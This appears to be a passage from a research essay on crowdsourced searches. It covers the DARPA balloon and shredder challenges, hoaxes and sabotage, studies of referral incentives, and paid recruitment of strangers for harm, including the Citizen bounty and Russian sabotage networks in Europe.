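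The MIT team received more than 200 reported balloon sightings, of which 30 to 40 were accurate. Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues (2012), in *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing*, count 186 reports, 62 of them true. They don't explain why their figures differ, but most reports were false on either count. Manuel Cebrian later said that "the real challenge in the 2009 balloon competition was filtering out misinformation". He had kept fairly quiet about this because he wanted to promote the team's payment rule, according to *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge*.

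### Hoaxes in the balloon hunt

DARPA found that many false reports were deliberate attempts by teams to confuse the others, and that people who believed these reports passed them on. About 3,000 Nerdfighters monitored other teams' messages and ran a misinformation campaign. In Royal Oak, Michigan, someone put up a decoy balloon, accompanied by an impostor DARPA official. Other false reports came from people who had seen a different red balloon.

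Other hoaxers sent doctored photographs. Most showed a balloon from a distance, without the DARPA agent and banner present at every real site. DARPA had not announced either beforehand, so hoaxers who had never seen a real balloon did not know to add them.

The iSchools team exposed two fabricated photographs, one from Providence and one from Albany, by getting people nearby to check. But it finished tenth because it had few sightings of its own.

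### How teams checked reports

*Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* describes how the MIT team read through reports looking for inconsistencies, because it had no trusted people to send out and no time to write software. Honest people reporting the same balloon described its location differently, giving an address, a crossroads or a landmark. Hoaxers who sent several reports of one false location tended to repeat it word for word. The team also compared the sender's internet address with the claimed location, and rejected a Florida sighting that came from the Los Angeles area.

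Georgia Tech's team preferred to talk to people. Trewhitt recalls that everyone the team spoke to by phone turned out to be telling the truth, presumably because hoaxers avoided the phone, so the team never learned whether it could recognize a liar. It could not ask its own 1,400 members to check tips, because rivals were reading its Facebook group and would have learned the locations. Trewhitt later suggested adding a smaller, invitation-only team that sees every tip to the open one.

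The iSchools team gave little weight to tweets from new accounts with no followers, and more to photographs tagged with the phone's location. Its most elaborate check concerned a balloon in Scottsdale, Arizona. A rival team had accidentally published the sighting and then tried to cover it up by naming another state. The iSchools team worked out who had written the original post and roughly where that person lived, then matched the photograph to other pictures of a nearby park.

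Teams with many trusted members could send someone to check a report. DARPA found that confirmation typically came less than two hours after the first report. DARPA's website also showed teams how many of their locations were correct, a check that a coordinator looking for a missing person would not have.

### What the submissions show

In *Bandit strategies in social search*, Chen, Rahwan and Cebrian (2016) analyzed the locations that 42 registered teams and an unknown number of anonymous entrants submitted to DARPA. False locations far outnumbered true ones, and some were outside the United States, so a few teams can't have done basic checks. Several teams often submitted the same false location, which suggests they fell for the same hoax or copied from the same source.

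Higher-ranked teams generally submitted more locations. Skill at telling true locations from false ones did not reliably predict a team's rank, but skill multiplied by the number of locations did. This is only weak evidence that better checking helped, since the number of locations predicted rank by itself. The measure of skill is also indirect. Many teams submitted only once, so Chen and colleagues grouped teams of similar rank, and they could not see the reports teams had rejected.

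They then treated the hunt as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to the best one so far. In the hunt, the machines are sources of information, such as Twitter or a rival willing to trade. Testing a location and gaining access to a new source both take time.

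In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the choice of strategy made little difference when all sources were equally reliable. When sources differed and only a few had certain locations, it worked well to assume that little-tried sources were good until shown otherwise. When every location was equally common, it was better to stick with the best source and avoid the delay of switching. They recommend mostly sticking with the best source when a team doesn't know which situation it is in. They had no data on how long teams took to gain access to a new source, so they guessed.

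### The Shredder Challenge

A false sighting wastes time but leaves the true sightings intact. When participants all work on the same thing, one of them can destroy the others' work, as Cebrian found two years later.

DARPA opened the Shredder Challenge on 27 October 2011. It had shredded five sets of handwritten documents into more than 10,000 pieces and posted images of the pieces online as five puzzles. The easiest had about 200 pieces and the hardest more than 6,000. The first team to reconstruct the documents and answer questions about them would win $50,000. Only about 70 of the almost 9,000 registered teams finished even the easiest puzzle.

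Cebrian, by then at the University of California, San Diego, started two weeks late with a group of graduate students. They built a virtual table on which anyone could move the pieces. If the team won, participants would get a dollar for each edge they matched correctly, the person who recruited them would get 50 cents, and that person's recruiter would get 25 cents. More than 3,600 people took part. They finished three puzzles in about four days, and the team was in the top three when DARPA updated its rankings on 20 November, according to UC San Diego.

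The attacks began that night. Someone scattered pieces that others had joined, then started piling pieces on top of one another, which was harder to undo. The website let users move many pieces at once, a feature meant to help honest players, and the attacker used it to sweep large parts of the puzzle into a heap. On the third night, he pushed pieces off the edge of the table.

The team had recorded every move, so it could restore an earlier version, and did so twice. It blocked the attacker's accounts and internet address, but he returned with new ones. It then made registration compulsory, prevented stacking and allowed each user only one move every 30 seconds. For the last puzzle, it admitted only some of its 20 best performers. It finished sixth. The winning team used software to suggest matches and people to check them. (The university's news release credits its own team with finishing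 a fourth puzzle, but later analysis of the team's logs put that puzzle at about 10 percent complete.)

### Who attacked, and how much damage they did

On 24 November the attacker emailed the team anonymously. He said the contest should have been about programming and called crowdsourcing "basically cheating". He also claimed to have recruited a horde of helpers on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Iyad Rahwan, who worked with Cebrian, later blamed a 4chan crowd for the attack in an essay for Nautilus.

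Nicolas Stefanovitch, a data scientist, spent months analyzing more than 300,000 log entries and concluded that two people had done almost all the damage. New users did arrive at about the time of the supposed call on 4chan, but the attack was tiny at that point. Stefanovitch suspects that any recruits soon got bored because they had nothing to gain. If so, the saboteur tried and failed to mobilize strangers at short notice without offering a reward.

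A journalist found the attacker because he had first logged in with an email address from his own web domain. He was a software engineer who had entered the contest with a friend, reached the top 50 and did not expect to win. He had found no rule against sabotage, and described his motive as "pure malign mischief".

Before the first attack, 342 people had made 39,299 moves on the fourth puzzle over 38 hours. One attacker undid their progress with 416 moves in about 55 minutes.

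The crowd could deal with ordinary mistakes. On the third puzzle, people restored 86 percent of wrongly broken joins within ten minutes. They also repaired one small attack that the organizers had not noticed. A saboteur used 190 moves to break 88 correct joins in a little over two minutes. Sixteen people needed 628 moves and 199 seconds to restore all but two of them.

The lasting damage from the attacks was to participation. Afterward, the crowd was about two thirds as efficient as before, took about ten times as long to recover from setbacks, and gained no productive new members. Cebrian said that people "just panicked" and that confidence is hard to restore online.

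The team's own defenses must have caused some of the slowdown. A limit of one move every 30 seconds would slow any crowd, and compulsory registration puts newcomers off. UC San Diego acknowledged that its system for vetting volunteers had held back new users. Nearly everyone who had worked on the fourth puzzle before the attacks came back at least once, so they had not all given up. Cebrian was confident that his team would have solved everything within a week without the attacks, but the fifth puzzle was by far the largest, and his claim cannot be tested.

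### Attacks on a team's reputation

Rutherford and colleagues report that opponents of CrowdScanner, the team that found three of the five suspects in the 2012 Tag Challenge, sabotaged its website and impersonated it on social media. Someone also ran a smear campaign against the team on Twitter. Nobody has measured how many recruits or reports the team lost as a result.

A team's reputation is an obvious target for sabotage, because anyone who photographs a suspect can choose which team to send the picture to. An impostor can trick people into sending the picture elsewhere, or make promises in the team's name and break them. An unknown coordinator would be easier to impersonate than a university team, because the public would have no established account to compare with the fake one.

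### When rivals attack each other's crowds

In *Crowdsourcing contest dilemma*, Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues (2014) use game theory to work out whether such attacks are exceptional. In their model, two teams compete for one prize, which goes to the team with the better final result. Each team can work in-house, which gives a result of 0, or use a crowd, which gives a result equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Both teams see the crowds' results and then decide whether to attack. An attack costs *q*, a fraction of the prize, and lowers the rival's result by *d*.

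Suppose both teams use crowds and the trailing team is close enough for an attack to put it ahead. It gains from attacking only if the leader does not attack too, because two attacks cancel out. The leader wants to attack only if it expects to be attacked. Neither has a choice that is always best, so in equilibrium each attacks with a certain probability:

- leader: 1 − *q*
- trailing team: *q*

The trailing team wins if it attacks and the leader does not, which has a probability of *q* × *q*. If an attack costs a fifth of the prize, the leader attacks 80 percent of the time and the trailing team wins 4 percent of the time. If the cost rises to three fifths, the leader attacks 40 percent of the time and the trailing team wins 36 percent. The expected number of attacks is one in both cases, so raising the cost doesn't reduce attacks. It does help the trailing team, because the leader is less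 willing to pay for a counterattack.

Cebrian, who worked on the model, told the journalist that he couldn't think of any incentive that would stop attacks. This claim is stronger than the model supports, because when attacks sometimes fail, nobody attacks if the cost exceeds the prize multiplied by the chance of success. If half of all attacks fail, for example, a cost above half the prize is enough to stop them.

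Limiting the damage from an attack is more promising. If an attack can lower a result by less than 0.5, both teams use crowds no matter what attacks cost. If it can lower a result by 0.75, both work in-house unless an attack costs at least 89 percent of the prize. This favors designs that limit how much any single user can change. The San Diego team's virtual table had no such limit.

The model covers two rivals who want the same money. It fits the San Diego attacker poorly because he did not expect to win the prize. A coordinator with its own task may have no such rival, but it could still attract people who object to the task or enjoy causing trouble, and the model cannot predict how many people would do so.

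### Paying recruiters to check

Naroditskiy and colleagues had earlier proposed leaving the checking to recruiters. If Dave reports a balloon, Carol, who recruited him, can check the report before it goes to the coordinator. This costs her some effort, *c*. If she passes on a false report without checking, she pays a penalty. Let *t* be the share of reports that are true. Carol will check if

penalty ≥ *c* ÷ (1 − *t*)

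and she will take part at all if

her payment for a true report ≥ *c* ÷ *t*

Suppose checking a report takes Carol effort worth 20 dollars. If a third of reports are true, as in the paper's count for the balloon hunt, the penalty must be at least 30 dollars and her payment at least 60. If 95 percent were true, a payment of about 21 dollars would be enough, but the penalty would have to be 400 dollars. Carol would rarely catch a false report, so only a large penalty would make her keep checking.

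The MIT team's recursive incentive is the cheapest split contract for this purpose. It gives the finder's direct recruiter a quarter of the money however long the chain is, while any other split gives some recruiter on the chain less.

The scheme would be hard to use in an open contest. The MIT team fined nobody, and a volunteer who had joined through a web link could refuse to pay. The model also assumes that false reports are honest mistakes and that Carol can always spot them. A hoaxer could recruit himself under a false name and vouch for his own report. In 2009, the reports for half of the balloons came from people who had no recruiter to check them.

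### Cheaper fakes

Many of the filters that worked in 2009 depended on hoaxers having little time or skill. Making a convincing fake photograph required skill with editing software, but an image generator can now produce one from a short description. A language model can describe one false sighting in twenty different ways, so identical wording is no longer a reliable warning sign. Once a real photograph is public, a hoaxer can copy the banner and the agent from it into a fake. Phone calls are also less reassuring now that software can imitate a human voice.

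If 40 of 200 reports are accurate, a team has to check an average of five reports for each accurate one. If hoaxers sent ten times as many false reports, the team would have to check 41. These contests are too old to show how many false reports a coordinator would face today.

AI also makes some kinds of checking easier. A model can compare hundreds of reports with maps and street photographs, which took a room full of people in 2009. But a hoaxer can use the same tools to make a false report match the map. The most reliable check is still to send a trusted person to look, which takes about as long as it did before.

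### How much checking slows a search

In the balloon hunt, checking reports took much less time than recruiting. By Chen and colleagues' count, teams had collectively submitted all ten correct locations within 362 minutes of the launch, but MIT's winning entry came after 532 minutes. That 170-minute gap is about a third of the nearly nine-hour hunt, but only about 6 percent of the roughly 48 hours that had passed since the MIT team started recruiting. Checking may not explain the whole gap, because MIT may not yet have received some of the locations that other teams had submitted. A coordinator with enough trusted people can also check many reports at once, so a two-hour delay for each report need not add up to days.

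In the Shredder Challenge, by contrast, the San Diego crowd solved three puzzles in about four days, then completed only about a tenth of the next one in the remaining two weeks. That puzzle was about twice as large as the one before, which explains only part of the slowdown. The team had recruited quickly but could not tell honest strangers from hostile ones fast enough to protect the team's work. A coordinator collecting separate facts that someone can confirm by looking will probably spend more time finding people than checking what they send. Vetting strangers may well take longer than recruiting them if they have to build on each other's work.

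## Controlled experiments on referral pay and recruitment speed

Each team in the search contests made the same offer to everybody, so nobody can say how many people would have joined the MIT team under a different payment rule. Researchers can measure the effect of a payment rule by randomly assigning people to different rewards. They have done this several times for ordinary referral pay, but hardly ever for the recursive incentive.

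### An innovation contest

*Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* describes an attempt to use the MIT team's rule to find good ideas on Climate CoLab, an MIT website where anyone can propose ways to deal with climate change. Judges choose finalists, and the best proposal usually wins a Grand Prize of $10,000. In April 2014 the staff added a recursive incentive for recruiters, starting at $1,000 for whoever had invited the Grand Prize winner. Recruiters could get a personal link by entering an email address, without joining the site.

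Over 36,000 people clicked on one of these links in 2014 and in two smaller repeats, and over 1,000 of them asked for a link of their own. Only 351 people joined the site as new members, and 57 of those worked on a proposal, or about one contributor for every 630 people who clicked.

The recruits were much more active than other members. About 16 percent of them contributed to a proposal, compared with 1.6 percent of the other 78,039 members. The evidence that their proposals were better is weaker. Of the 57 recruits who contributed, 16 became finalists (28 percent), compared with 19 percent of other contributors. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. (The paper also contains a few slips. It gives the share of other members who became finalists as 0.003 percent, but its own counts make it 0.3 percent.)

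The study had no control group. It compared the recruits with everyone else who had registered, including people who may have joined just to look around or vote. The recruits had come through a page about a prize for the best proposal, so they might have been more likely to write one regardless of what their friends could earn. A fair test would have offered some members the recursive incentive, others an ordinary referral fee and others nothing.

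The study also provides little evidence about the payments further up the chain. Members or staff had directly recruited 309 of the 351 recruits, and only 42 came through someone whom the referral contest had brought in. Five of those 42 contributed to proposals, and three of the five became finalists, compared with 13 of the 52 contributors among the direct recruits. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance. Still, one of the three, recruited through a chain of people new to the site, won the Grand Prize in 2014.

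### A randomized test with charity points

In *Referral Incentives in Crowdfunding*, Naroditskiy, Stein and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people to the recursive incentive or other offers. They built a website to support a fundraising campaign by the charity Cancer Research UK. Signing up was free and added one point to a shared total. They promised to donate £500 when the total reached 1,000 points and another £500 at 10,000.

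Everyone who signed up was then invited to tell friends and offered one of four rewards. The table covers 412 people, mostly students at the University of Southampton.

| Extra points for a friend who signs up | People | Share who brought in a sign-up | Visits from friends | Sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 2% | 37 | 5 |
| One | 104 | 5% | 98 | 6 |
| Three | 103 | 11% | 218 | 24 |
| Recursive: one, then a half for a friend's friend, and so on | 103 | 1% | 103 | 2 |

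Three points worked clearly better than no points, and better than the recursive offer. The recursive offer is always worth at least as much as the one-point offer, but it brought in about the same number of visits and fewer sign-ups (two, compared with six). That difference is too small to mean much. One person was responsible for eight of the 24 sign-ups in the three-point group.

The rewards were also unusual because they were points toward donations, not cash. The final total was only just above 2,000 points, so nobody could expect their friends to trigger the next donation. People who responded to three points were presumably not calculating what those points would achieve. Cash might have produced a different result.

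The experiment was also a poor test of long chains. None of the referred friends recruited anyone, so no one earned the half or quarter points. The website also assigned people to groups individually as they signed up, apparently including referred friends. A friend of someone with the recursive offer would therefore usually have received a different offer, which gave them less reason, or none, to continue the chain.

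Complexity may have put people off. Early users complained that the points were hard to understand, so Naroditskiy and colleagues redesigned the site and discarded the earlier results. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* also mentions that a recursive reward is difficult to explain quickly.

### Paying for each recruit

The evidence is better for paying people for each friend they bring in. Eddy, Sacks-Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Recruitment of Adolescents Aged 16-18 Years in a Web-Based Peer Network*, randomly assigned Australian teenagers to one of two payments for an online survey. One group got a flat 5 Australian dollars. In the other, the teenager and any friends who completed the survey each got another 5 dollars for every friend who completed it, up to 30 dollars per person.

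Of the 157 teenagers given the higher offer, 18.5 percent brought in at least one friend, compared with 5.6 percent of the 162 offered the flat payment. The higher-offer group recruited an average of 0.25 friends each, compared with 0.06 in the flat-payment group. Based on average payments, each additional friend cost about 22 Australian dollars. The true effect may be smaller, because more teenagers in the flat-payment group quit after learning what they would get. The researchers had expected about half of the higher-offer group to recruit someone.

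Payment also helped in a trial that counted completed tasks. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Monetary incentives and peer referral in promoting secondary distribution of HIV self-testing*, studied 309 men in China who ordered HIV self-test kits and could pass kits on to people they knew. In the unpaid group, each man got an average of 0.57 others to take a test and upload the result. The average was 0.98 in a second group, where the man and the other person each received $3 per verified test. A third group, which was paid the same and also had a personal link for others to order kits, averaged 1.78. Men in that group could refer ten people instead of five, so the link may not explain the whole increase.

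These men had already chosen to order a kit, and a local gay-led organization ran the service. An unknown coordinator making a more unusual request would probably do worse, even if it paid the same.

When few people recruit, even a large relative improvement produces few recruits. *Symbolic Incentives and the Recruitment of Volunteers for Citizen Science Projects*, by Cicognani, Stein and colleagues, describes an email to 384,168 volunteers who lend spare computing power to science. The email asked them to recruit friends, and a random three quarters of them could earn badges for doing so. The badges more than doubled the share who recruited anyone, from 0.014 to 0.034 percent. In three weeks, the whole campaign brought in 157 people, of whom 57 contributed any computing time. Recruitment peaked on the day of the email, halved the next day and had almost stopped within a week.

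Raising the reward doesn't always help. Naroditskiy and colleagues cite an experiment by Castillo, Petrie and Wardell that offered people a charity donation for posting about a cause on Facebook. 37 percent posted for a $1 donation, and 39 percent posted for a $5 donation.

Who gets the money may matter more. *Why Prosocial Referral Incentives Work* reports two field experiments and a laboratory experiment in which rewards for the invited friend brought in more people than rewards for the sender. One reason is that the friend has to do the work of signing up. The MIT team paid its recruits nothing for joining, so it may have missed some people who would have signed up for a few dollars.

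A coordinator can also choose its seeds more carefully, but that takes time. Helms, Hamdiui and colleagues (2021), in *Applications and Recruitment Performance of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling*, reviewed 18 studies that recruited participants online through their friends. The share of participants who recruited anyone ranged from 9 to 55 percent. In studies that gathered many seeds online with little vetting, a smaller share of seeds tended to recruit anyone. In other studies, researchers first phoned or met potential seeds to check that they were motivated. The studies differed in many other ways, so the review can't show how much the vetting helped.

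Health programs commonly let each participant invite three people, although some participants could recruit many more. In *Mechanism Design for Public Health Referrals*, Neoh, Choo and colleagues (2026) use theory and simulations to study how to let people choose their own number. If every successful referral pays the same, people ask for every invitation they might use. Someone with a 90 percent chance of recruiting two people and a 10 percent chance of recruiting eight would ask for eight. The program then has to set aside money for eight recruits but can expect only 2.6. The MIT rule avoids this budget problem by capping the payout for each balloon.

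### Recruitment speed at Langley Castle

Most of these experiments measured how many people joined, not how fast. In *Homophily and the Speed of Social Mobilization*, Alstott, Madnick and Velu (2014) studied speed in a contest run by Langley Castle, a hotel in northern England. In July 2011, participants searched for five knights, three in British parks and two on Google's online maps. The contest used the recursive incentive, starting at £1,000 for the first person to report a knight, and also offered prizes to the founders of the largest teams.

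The contest that Alstott and colleagues call a field experiment made everyone the same offer and did not assign participants to groups. Its results can therefore show which recruits joined sooner, but not whether the recursive incentive worked.

Registration opened a month before the search and drew 1,089 sign-ups, including 148 seeds, of whom 97 recruited nobody. The branching factor was 0.86, slightly higher than the MIT team's 0.80 in the balloon hunt. But recruits signed up an average of 6.7 days after their recruiters, compared with about nine hours for the MIT team. Both contests used the same payment rule, so the rule alone doesn't determine the pace. The MIT team's recruits had less than three days to join, which probably explains much of the difference.

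Recruits joined sooner if they lived in the same city as their recruiter, or if both had first heard of the contest from the same kind of source, such as family or the media. Being the same gender or a similar age made no clear difference. In their list of contests, Rutherford and colleagues say Langley Castle showed that similar friends mobilize faster, but this was true of only two of the four traits. Slower recruitment between cities is a drawback for a nationwide search, which depends on distant friends.

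The analysis covers only people who eventually joined, so it can't show whether nearby friends were more likely to accept an invitation. It also measures each person's delay from when their recruiter signed up. If Carol joins on Monday and tells Dave on Friday, Dave appears to have taken four days even if he joins at once.

This affects the comparison between Facebook and email in *Effect of Media Usage Selection on Social Mobilization Speed* (Wang, Madnick and colleagues, 2015), which used data from the same contest. Half of the people recruited through Facebook joined within 1.08 days of their recruiter, compared with 7.68 days for email. Wang and colleagues then adjusted for age, gender, timing and whether recruiter and recruit had used the same medium. Among the 322 people with complete information, someone who had not yet joined was 1.84 times as likely to do so at any given time if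 invited through Facebook.

People chose how to invite their friends, so the difference may come from the kind of people who used Facebook. It may also come from timing, because the website let people who registered through Facebook invite their friends immediately, whereas others may have waited days to forward an email. If so, a coordinator could speed up recruitment on any platform by asking for invitations at sign-up.

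The two studies also produced conflicting results about deadlines. Alstott and colleagues found that recruits joined faster as the contest approached, while Wang and colleagues found the opposite in their smaller sample.

### Hiring from a standing pool

A coordinator can avoid referrals by hiring from a standing pool of people who have already signed up to do paid tasks. The best-known example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that opened in 2005. Liu and Miao put its workforce at 100,000. Marketplaces where AI agents hire people are also standing pools. The branching factor doesn't matter here, because the coordinator only needs enough members to see and accept the task.

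In *Crowds in Two Seconds* (2011), Michael Bernstein and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers a small wage to stay on call and could gather a group about two seconds after a request. That time doesn't include enrolling the workers or hiring them to wait.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that higher pay led Mechanical Turk workers to complete more tasks, but not to do them more accurately. Later experiments by Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues (2015) found that bonuses for good work can improve quality, but only on some tasks.

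A pool's main limitation is that it reaches only its members. If 100,000 workers were spread evenly over the US population, a town of 30,000 people would have about nine of them, and some would be asleep or busy. That is a problem when someone must do a task in that town within the hour, though not when the task is labeling pictures. Referrals can reach people who have never heard of the marketplace.

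The Australian survey used both methods. Advertisements on Instagram and Facebook brought in only 37 of the 319 participants, and those on Snapchat and TikTok brought in none. The other 282 came from an existing panel of students who take surveys for small payments. Panel members were only about half as likely as the social media recruits to get a given friend to take part. Eddy and colleagues suggest that people used to quick payments for short surveys saw little appeal in contacting friends for money they might never receive. If so, an existing pool can supply workers quickly, but its members are poorly suited to starting referral chains.

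Referrals also added little to the Southampton experiment. The researchers emailed 17,686 students, and only 37 of the 412 sign-ups came through a friend's link.

### The recursive incentive on its own

Paying people for each recruit usually brings in more recruits, but no experiment has shown that also paying the recruiter's recruiter helps. Those extra payments can matter only if recruits recruit others. None did in Southampton, and the Australian survey didn't allow it. Naroditskiy and colleagues cite a study by Goel, Watts and Goldstein of seven online settings, in which most of the spread through friends stopped after one step.

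Longer chains formed in the balloon hunt and at Langley Castle, where participants could win cash and had a date to work toward. The recursive incentive may be useful under those conditions, but neither contest had a comparison group. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign some referral trees to the recursive incentive and others to an ordinary referral fee that cost about as much. Recruits would need to get the same offer as their recruiters.

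Future experiments would need many more people than the Southampton experiment, which had just over 100. If 5 percent of participants recruited someone for an ordinary fee and 7 percent did so under the recursive incentive, an experiment would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if people in the same recruitment tree behaved alike.

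## Paid recruitment of strangers for harmful purposes

The contests and experiments after 2009 asked people to do harmless or useful things. In its 2010 project report, DARPA asked whether greed alone could make a task with an "ill-purpose" spread from friend to friend. DARPA did not know, but hoped that such a task would meet "significant transmission friction".

DARPA reasoned that inviting a friend amounts to endorsing the cause. The MIT team thought its payment rule would probably work only if people believed they were joining something moral and good. DARPA also worried that adversaries without their own satellites or spies could use paid crowds to gather intelligence inside the United States.

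Even moderate reluctance to take part would make referral chains much shorter. If half of the MIT team's recruits had refused because of the purpose, its branching factor would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.40, and each seed would have led to about 1.7 sign-ups instead of five. A coordinator would then have to recruit most participants directly.

### The experiments DARPA proposed

DARPA suggested four follow-up experiments, partly because members of the Intelligence Science Board wanted to study more realistic intelligence problems. The most relevant was a balloon hunt in another country, such as Turkey, with team leaders only from other regions, such as the United States, Europe and India. DARPA wanted to learn how foreign interests could mobilize people with a different culture, language and religion, and how local teams would deal with the foreign ones.

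In another proposed experiment, one team would take an action from a known list, such as launching a balloon of a certain color, and a second team would use a crowd to work out which action it had taken. A third would have teams get a message to a particular person at an unknown location and bring back a reply, and the last would run the hunt without a prize.

It is unclear whether DARPA carried out any of these four proposals. Its later public contests, the Shredder Challenge and the CLIQR Quest, do not match any of them. The 2012 Tag Challenge may be the closest to the Turkish proposal, because the winning team had no members in any of the target cities. A hunt in Turkey would have tested only whether foreigners could recruit people for a harmless game.

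### A reward for finding the wrong man

In May 2021, the crime-alert app Citizen offered a cash reward that led people in Los Angeles to search for an innocent man. After a wildfire broke out in the Pacific Palisades neighborhood, Citizen received a tip that an arsonist had started it. That Saturday night, the company's chief executive, Andrew Frame, decided to have the suspect caught live on the app's new streaming service, according to Vice's *‘FIND THIS FUCK’*. Gizmodo's *Citizen CEO Personally Put Up the Bounty* reports that he offered $10,000 of his own money "as a test". The reward later rose to $30,000.

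Citizen posted the man's photograph, which an estimated 860,000 people saw. Fox LA's *Citizen app sets off manhunt for Palisades wildfire arson suspect* puts views at more than a million and describes residents sharing the picture on Facebook. The Miami Herald reported that the photograph and the reward stayed up for 15 hours and that police received many mistaken tips about the man, whom they had talked to that Saturday and cleared. Police later arrested another man, and prosecutors charged him with starting the fire. Citizen called the post "a mistake we are taking very seriously".

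If all 860,000 people saw the photograph in those 15 hours, it reached about 950 people a minute, compared with about two sign-ups a minute for the MIT team. But the audience figures don't show how many people went out to look. Citizen also already had its users, partly because city and county officials had urged residents to download the app during the covid pandemic. And because the reward depended on an arrest, the company paid nothing for wrong tips, but the police had to deal with them.

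Users thought they were helping to catch an arsonist, so the case does not settle DARPA's question. It fits the MIT team's conjecture, which concerns what people believe a task is for. A coordinator who is mistaken or lying about a task's purpose can attract the same goodwill as one who describes it accurately.

### People hired from a distance in Europe

Better evidence on greed comes from Europe, where Russian intelligence services and criminal gangs pay people they find online to commit sabotage and violence. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports figures from the intelligence firm Dragonfly showing that Russian officers carried out 64 percent of recorded incidents before 2022, but fewer than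 one in ten since 2024. Local criminals and people hired online have largely replaced them.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, keeps a list of these cases with the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, including foiled plots. The incidents range from graffiti to arson and bombs. Of the 172 people the paper identifies as involved, about 95 percent had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and 44 had criminal records.

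Money was their most important motive. ICCT found clear pro-Kremlin views in only 26 of the 172 people, and most of those 26 were still willing to take payment. Euractiv's *How money drives Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) comes to the same conclusion. Money alone is therefore enough to recruit some people for harmful tasks. DARPA, however, had asked about recruitment that spreads by itself.

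The pay was often low. About half of the 172 people traveled to the target country for the job, and most of them received only a few hundred euros. Committed sympathizers often got several thousand, probably because they were willing to attempt more ambitious attacks. In 2009, a person could get 2,000 dollars for spotting a balloon in a park, though few people had that chance. Many of the people hired for sabotage were unemployed or in debt, so they may have accepted sums that most people would refuse.

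Most of the recruits were adults. In *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, Schuurman (2026) studied 145 people and found that they were typically men in their mid-thirties. The German broadcaster DW gives an average age of 30 for the 131 people in the first version of ICCT's list. In the current version, 25 of the 172 people were 21 or younger, and the youngest was 16.

Criminal gangs seem to rely more on the young. In April 2025, Europol, the EU's police agency, set up a task force on violence for hire, which had spread from Sweden to other countries. The task force made 193 arrests in its first six months, according to Europol's *Operational Taskforce GRIMM*. Slashdot's *193 Cybercrims Arrested, Accused of Plotting 'Violence-As-a-Service'* gives a breakdown:

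| Role | Arrests |
|---|---|
| Carried out or planned violence | 63 |
| Recruited others | 84 |
| Helped in other ways | 40 |
| Ordered the violence | 6 |

In its first year, Europol's task force made 280 arrests and identified more than 1,400 people with links to violence for hire, according to ABC News' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads*. Europol has since said that children are being recruited on an "industrial scale", according to ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026).

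### How often the attacks failed

According to DW, attackers carried out 89 (81 percent) of the first 110 incidents on ICCT's list, and authorities foiled the other 21. The real share of foiled plots is probably higher, because intelligence services do not always make them public.

Recruits also sometimes carry out an attack without achieving its aim. ICCT describes two men who traveled from Spain to Lithuania in 2024 to burn military equipment but could not set it alight. In November 2025, three men blew up a railway line in Poland, trying to derail trains, and one train narrowly missed the damaged section.

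The campaign as a whole has also failed to significantly reduce military aid to Ukraine, according to findings by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, reported in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). European defense spending rose by about 12 percent in both 2024 and 2025. But Kinga Redlowska, a researcher on illicit finance, argues in The Times' *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed attacks help Russia by creating fear and using up security resources. On that view, unreliable recruits are good enough. Unlike a team in the balloon hunt, which won nothing for finding nine balloons, a coordinator who wants to frighten people can benefit even from a fire that goes out.

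Recruits may also be getting more capable. Unskilled people hired in large numbers are still by far the largest group in the IISS study, but a growing number of more skilled recruits use methods such as homemade explosives. In the year to September 2026, arson attacks rose from 7 to 14 and incidents with explosives from 4 to 11.

### How many people the police caught

Arrest rates vary widely between countries. By Dragonfly's count, the Baltic states made 89 arrests for 100 incidents between January 2022 and August 2026, while Germany, France and the United Kingdom together made 69 for 210. Finland and Bulgaria had 24 incidents each and made no arrests. Police may arrest several people for one incident, so these figures don't show what share of attackers were caught. Cole notes that many of the incidents involved drones, ships or hacking, which have not led to arrests. Some countries also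 pursue suspects more actively than others.

The public lists may miss many incidents. ICCT lists 15 in Germany over four years, while German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone. The authorities rarely identified who was behind these attempts, and some may have had nothing to do with Russia or with paid recruits, so the true number could lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

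Cases also come to light late. ICCT's first list covered incidents up to July 2025 and had 110 entries. ICCT has since found another 29 from the same period, so the first list missed 21 percent of the 139 incidents now known.

Working from abroad only partly protects coordinators. In August and September 2026, police in Spain, Morocco and France arrested five people on suspicion of organizing or recruiting for violence elsewhere in Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026). Schuurman found that Russian officers use layers of intermediaries so they can deny involvement, but that their own carelessness sometimes exposes the connection.

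### Small networks and a large crowd

The known sabotage networks are far smaller than the one the MIT team built for the balloon hunt. At its average pace, the team needed less than an hour and a half to recruit as many people as ICCT has identified in four years. Polish prosecutors accuse one man of coordinating at least 30 people for Russia's Federal Security Service, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland is primary focus of Russian sabotage, finds international report* (2026). *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a recruiter in Russia who enlisted at least a dozen people across four EU countries in 2024.

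Undetected cases are unlikely to raise the total to the level of the balloon hunt. Even if ICCT had identified only one in ten of the people involved, the total would be about 1,700 in four years, well below the MIT team's 4,400.

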